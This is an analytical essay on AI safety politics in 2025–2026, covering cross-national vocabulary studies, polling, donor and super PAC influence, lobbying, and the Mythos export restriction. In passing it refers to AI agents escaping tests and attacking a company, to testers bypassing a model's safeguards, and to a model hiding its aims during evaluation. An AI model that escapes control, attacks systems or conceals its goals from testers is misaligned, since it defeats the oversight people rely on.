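In January 2026, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. The texts included the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and counted which words fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of words, *x* and *y*, with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

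NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p* is the share of windows that contain a given word, or both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

| Texts | Words most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
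| China (*anquan*) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as a service that must not disturb social order. They argue that the three governments use the same vocabulary but regulate different things, so cooperation can fail even when all of them want it.

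The Chinese result fits what people close to China's regulators said in 2026, that *anquan* still mainly meant control of information. The other two results are weaker. The AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" many times, so the European score partly reflects one legal formula. The claim about what Americans mean by safety seems to depend on one use each of "robustness" and "reliability". The published counts put each word in 15 windows, which is what a single use produces when the window is 15 words long.

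The study also treats three years as one period, so it cannot show how American usage changed when Trump replaced Biden. It assumes that all three powers have securitised AI, which is doubtful for Europe by the Copenhagen School's test. That test requires exceptional measures, but the AI Act went through three years of ordinary negotiation.

Still, the general warning is useful for deals such as the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, which did not define what counts as an incident.

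*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that scores how much a law or bill addresses five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The team interviewed 24 experts and wrote a 31-line scoring guide. Software splits a text into 200-word pieces, compares the meaning of each piece with each line, and keeps the best match. The team built the tool using 91 well-known policies, then tried it on 883 American documents.

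The team had chosen 20 of the 91 policies as models of safety policy. On a scale of 0 to 100, these averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. The two scores overlap partly because cybersecurity provisions count toward both in the scoring guide. But the overlap also matches Trump's June 2026 order, which treated frontier models entirely as a cyber danger.

The tool measures which subjects a text covers but, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge, does not distinguish a clause that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. A law that freed companies from safety tests could score as high on testing as one that required them. The tool might help a legislator with hundreds of bills to read, but a rising average score would not prove that laws were getting stricter.

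### What pollsters asked Americans

American pollsters asked about AI risk repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after agents had escaped from tests. Many people were worried in every poll, but how many and about what depended on the question.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, so the 38% is a better guide to serious worry than the combined 73% in the headline.

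A differently worded *Politico* poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious".

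Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when agents were widely covered in the news. Like most officials, the public worried more about misuse than about loss of control.

More people supported rules than feared extinction. In the same poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The result is more convincing because the question mentioned the slowdown, though people might have answered differently if it had also mentioned China. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

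More people wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac found that 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% would halt powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference. Yet *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of those voters may have had ordinary chatbots in mind, because Trump had recently made "Super Intelligence" the official name for all AI.

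It is harder to say how much public opinion changed. YouGov reported that concern was rising quickly, but the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, barely changed since March, before Mythos and the escapes. The events of 2026 seem to have changed officials' actions more than this general unease. However, a question about daily life would probably miss a new fear of catastrophe.

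### Philanthropy and the fellows in Washington

Opponents of AI regulation often say that a few rich donors manufactured the concern about AI. They mainly mean Open Philanthropy, which funded the founding of CSET in 2019. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that it also funded, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew attention to distant dangers and to licensing rules that would suit the largest AI companies. Horizon has said it does not direct its fellows' work.

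Two months later, *Politico* reported that RAND had helped write parts of Biden's order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

These reports show that the funding secured access, but not whether it influenced the conclusions people reached, since a foundation worried about AI would hire people who already shared that worry. The funding also filled a gap in congressional staffing. According to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* (Irwin, 2026), as late as October 2026 no member of the House seemed to employ a personal staff member who worked only on AI, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was hiring what looked like the first.

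A legislator without a specialist tends to rely on whoever offers one for free. The donor gains influence by choosing which subject gets an expert, even if nobody ever instructs the fellow. Congress could reduce that influence by paying for its own staff. The outside programmes continue, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced a group whose projects include better government evaluation of frontier models and stronger protection against biological threats.

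In September 2026 Trump's officials turned the complaint into a campaign against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has inspired many of its followers to work on AI safety. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Critics quoted by Forlini thought the attacks distracted from the public's growing concern.

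People from this small movement do hold important jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the officials said. But its members are mostly young, highly educated and left-leaning, so its influence cannot explain why Bannon wanted compulsory tests or why 86% of Americans wanted independent standards.

### Lobbying and the midterm elections

The companies' own political spending was much larger. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated: Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws, and Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large technology investment firm, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg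 Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) described the strategy on the OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz side as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who pushed them. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the campaign against Bores kept him out of Congress but did little for its donors' policy. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026,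 summarizing reporting by The Intercept).

After June the industry became more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's groups made the largest of these bets, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

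In the closest races most Republicans lost whichever network had backed them, so Public First overstated its side's success when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night. They were angry about electricity, water and jobs at least as much as safety, and a politician who opposes a data centre may have no view on testing models.

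Lobbying by AI companies also grew. OpenAI and Anthropic reached record spending in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In the third quarter, they and Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier (POGO 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent more than any other Big Tech company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Watchdog groups had money too, including $15 million for Public First Action's conservative AI project (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

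The highest total comes from *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter limits on political money. The main sums overlap, so adding them would count some dollars twice.

| What the figure counts | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts by AI companies and their leading figures to political groups before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
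| Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| Spending for and against Bores in one primary | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024 | About $37 million | POGO |
| Federal lobbying by Meta, July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Public First Action's project for conservatives | $15 million | Baeza Garcia |

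AI companies and their executives paid for campaigns on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, although the Campaign Legal Center treats their gifts as a single "influence operation" by the industry. In the most expensive race of the year, the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side. Yet Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants stronger AI rules, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

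Anthropic said that its gift to a non-profit linked to Public First could not be spent on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network himself. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A watchdog accused Leading the Future of breaking disclosure rules by moving more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

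Money probably had more effect through private access than through elections. Three rich men spoke to Trump, without having to spend anything, around the time he cancelled the signing of his testing order in May. Much of the lobbying also seems to have been a response to political attention, since companies spent most in 2026, when Congress already had at least 99 AI bills before it and the public was already alarmed.

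### Whether national security officials cared before Mythos

*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) instead attributes nearly all of the rise in attention to one model, Mythos. Rinehart recalls telling someone from the national security world that he had worked on AI policy for almost a decade. The person laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos," which Rinehart considers fundamentally true.

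The claim is false if taken literally, because the US government was already treating AI as a national security matter before Mythos appeared. Congress created a national security commission on AI in 2018, and the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China in 2022 partly because of military AI. In October 2024, Biden told the National Security Agency to run classified tests of frontier models. Max cites Pentagon and NATO documents on AI from 2024, along with the report that called for an AI Manhattan Project. The Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million nine months before Mythos appeared.

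The remark is closer to the truth if "cared" refers to what a company releases to the public. Before April 2026, most security officials saw AI as something to buy, or to keep from China. The 2024 memorandum was an exception, but it relied on companies to volunteer. Mythos made releasing a commercial product look like a security decision. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted all access to Mythos and Fable 5 under export rules. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity.

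Rinehart points out that officials did this without declaring an emergency or formally suspending any law. He calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies may release a model if they meet standards the government sets in secret. In the Copenhagen School's terms, this is a better example of successful securitisation than any of the speeches about extinction, because an exceptional measure followed and the company accepted it. Officials were responding to the threat of an attack on American computers, and had still not securitised loss of control.

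### Four explanations and five turning points

People who study the rise in attention to AI safety tend to favour one of four causes: jumps in capability and visible incidents, organised advocacy by experts, the interests of companies, or rivalry between states. A good explanation has to account for the fall in attention in early 2025 as well as the rises.

| Turning point | Capability and incidents | Expert advocacy | Company interests | Rivalry between states |
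|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI risk reaches heads of government | Explains the timing, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Explains why leaders heard about extinction | Explains the voluntary promises, but not Hinton's resignation | Explains why nobody paused, but not the new attention |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Explains why there was a summit, but not why Britain held it | Explains the focus on loss of control | Explains why testing stayed voluntary, but not the summit | Explains China's limited role, but not its invitation |
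| Early 2025: the turn to competition | Does not explain it, since models kept improving | Does not explain it, since experts kept warning | Explains some of the push for lighter rules | Explains the language of dominance, but not the timing |
| Mythos, April to June 2026 | Explains the alarm and the timing | Explains the ready-made plan for early testing, but not the urgency | Explains the delay and the shorter tests, but not the order itself | Explains the fear of slowing down, but not the wish to test |
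| September 2026 | Explains why leaders discussed escaped agents | Explains the proposals at the Security Council, but not the deal with China | Explains the voluntary White House accord | Explains the incident channel and the American refusal of global rules |

Advances in AI capability and incidents best explain when attention rose. Three of the four rises came within months of something politicians could see for themselves, and the Bletchley summit came within a year of ChatGPT. Advocacy cannot explain the timing, because experts had been giving governments roughly the same warnings since at least 2014. The experts did supply the content of policy, since officials in a hurry took up ideas that had already been written down, such as reporting of large training runs in 2023 and a period for the government to examine new models in 2026.

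Like advocacy, rivalry was present throughout, so it does not easily explain why attention rose when it did. It also worked both for and against safety. Fear of China helped turn senators against a pause in 2023, as Leach's study of the Senate hearings illustrates, and it justified dropping safety rules in 2025. Yet by late 2026 rivalry had given the American and Chinese governments a reason to warn each other about accidents. Rivalry seems to favour safety only when leaders think an accident could hurt their own country or start an unwanted conflict.

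Company interests explain the form of policy better than its direction. Companies got voluntary arrangements at nearly every turning point, even when their executives were publicly asking for regulation. But they could not stop California and New York from passing laws, and they failed to get Congress to block such laws even with the president's support. Political spending does not easily explain the policy shift in 2025 either, because the Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's heavy spending to late 2024, and the Republican platform had already promised in July of that year to revoke Biden's order.

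The American election explains early 2025 better than any of the four causes does. A comparison with Britain and China supports this. Britain faced the same models and the same competition from China, and in 2025 it renamed its institute but kept funding research into loss of control. China's government added more about loss of control to its guidance that year. The US government, which had changed hands in the election, turned away from the subject. Kingdon's theory allows for a change of government to shift attention in this way.

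This analysis relies on five episodes chosen because attention changed, so it overstates the effect of visible events. Plenty of evidence of danger did not change attention. In November 2024, British and American testers announced that they had bypassed a leading model's safeguards in most of their attempts, and hardly any politician reacted. By contrast, Mythos threatened banks and power companies, and the agents of July 2026 broke into a company that could describe the attack in public. Officials seem to respond when they can name a victim or easily imagine one. It would be harder to get their attention this way for a danger that has no victim yet, such as a model that hides its aims during tests.
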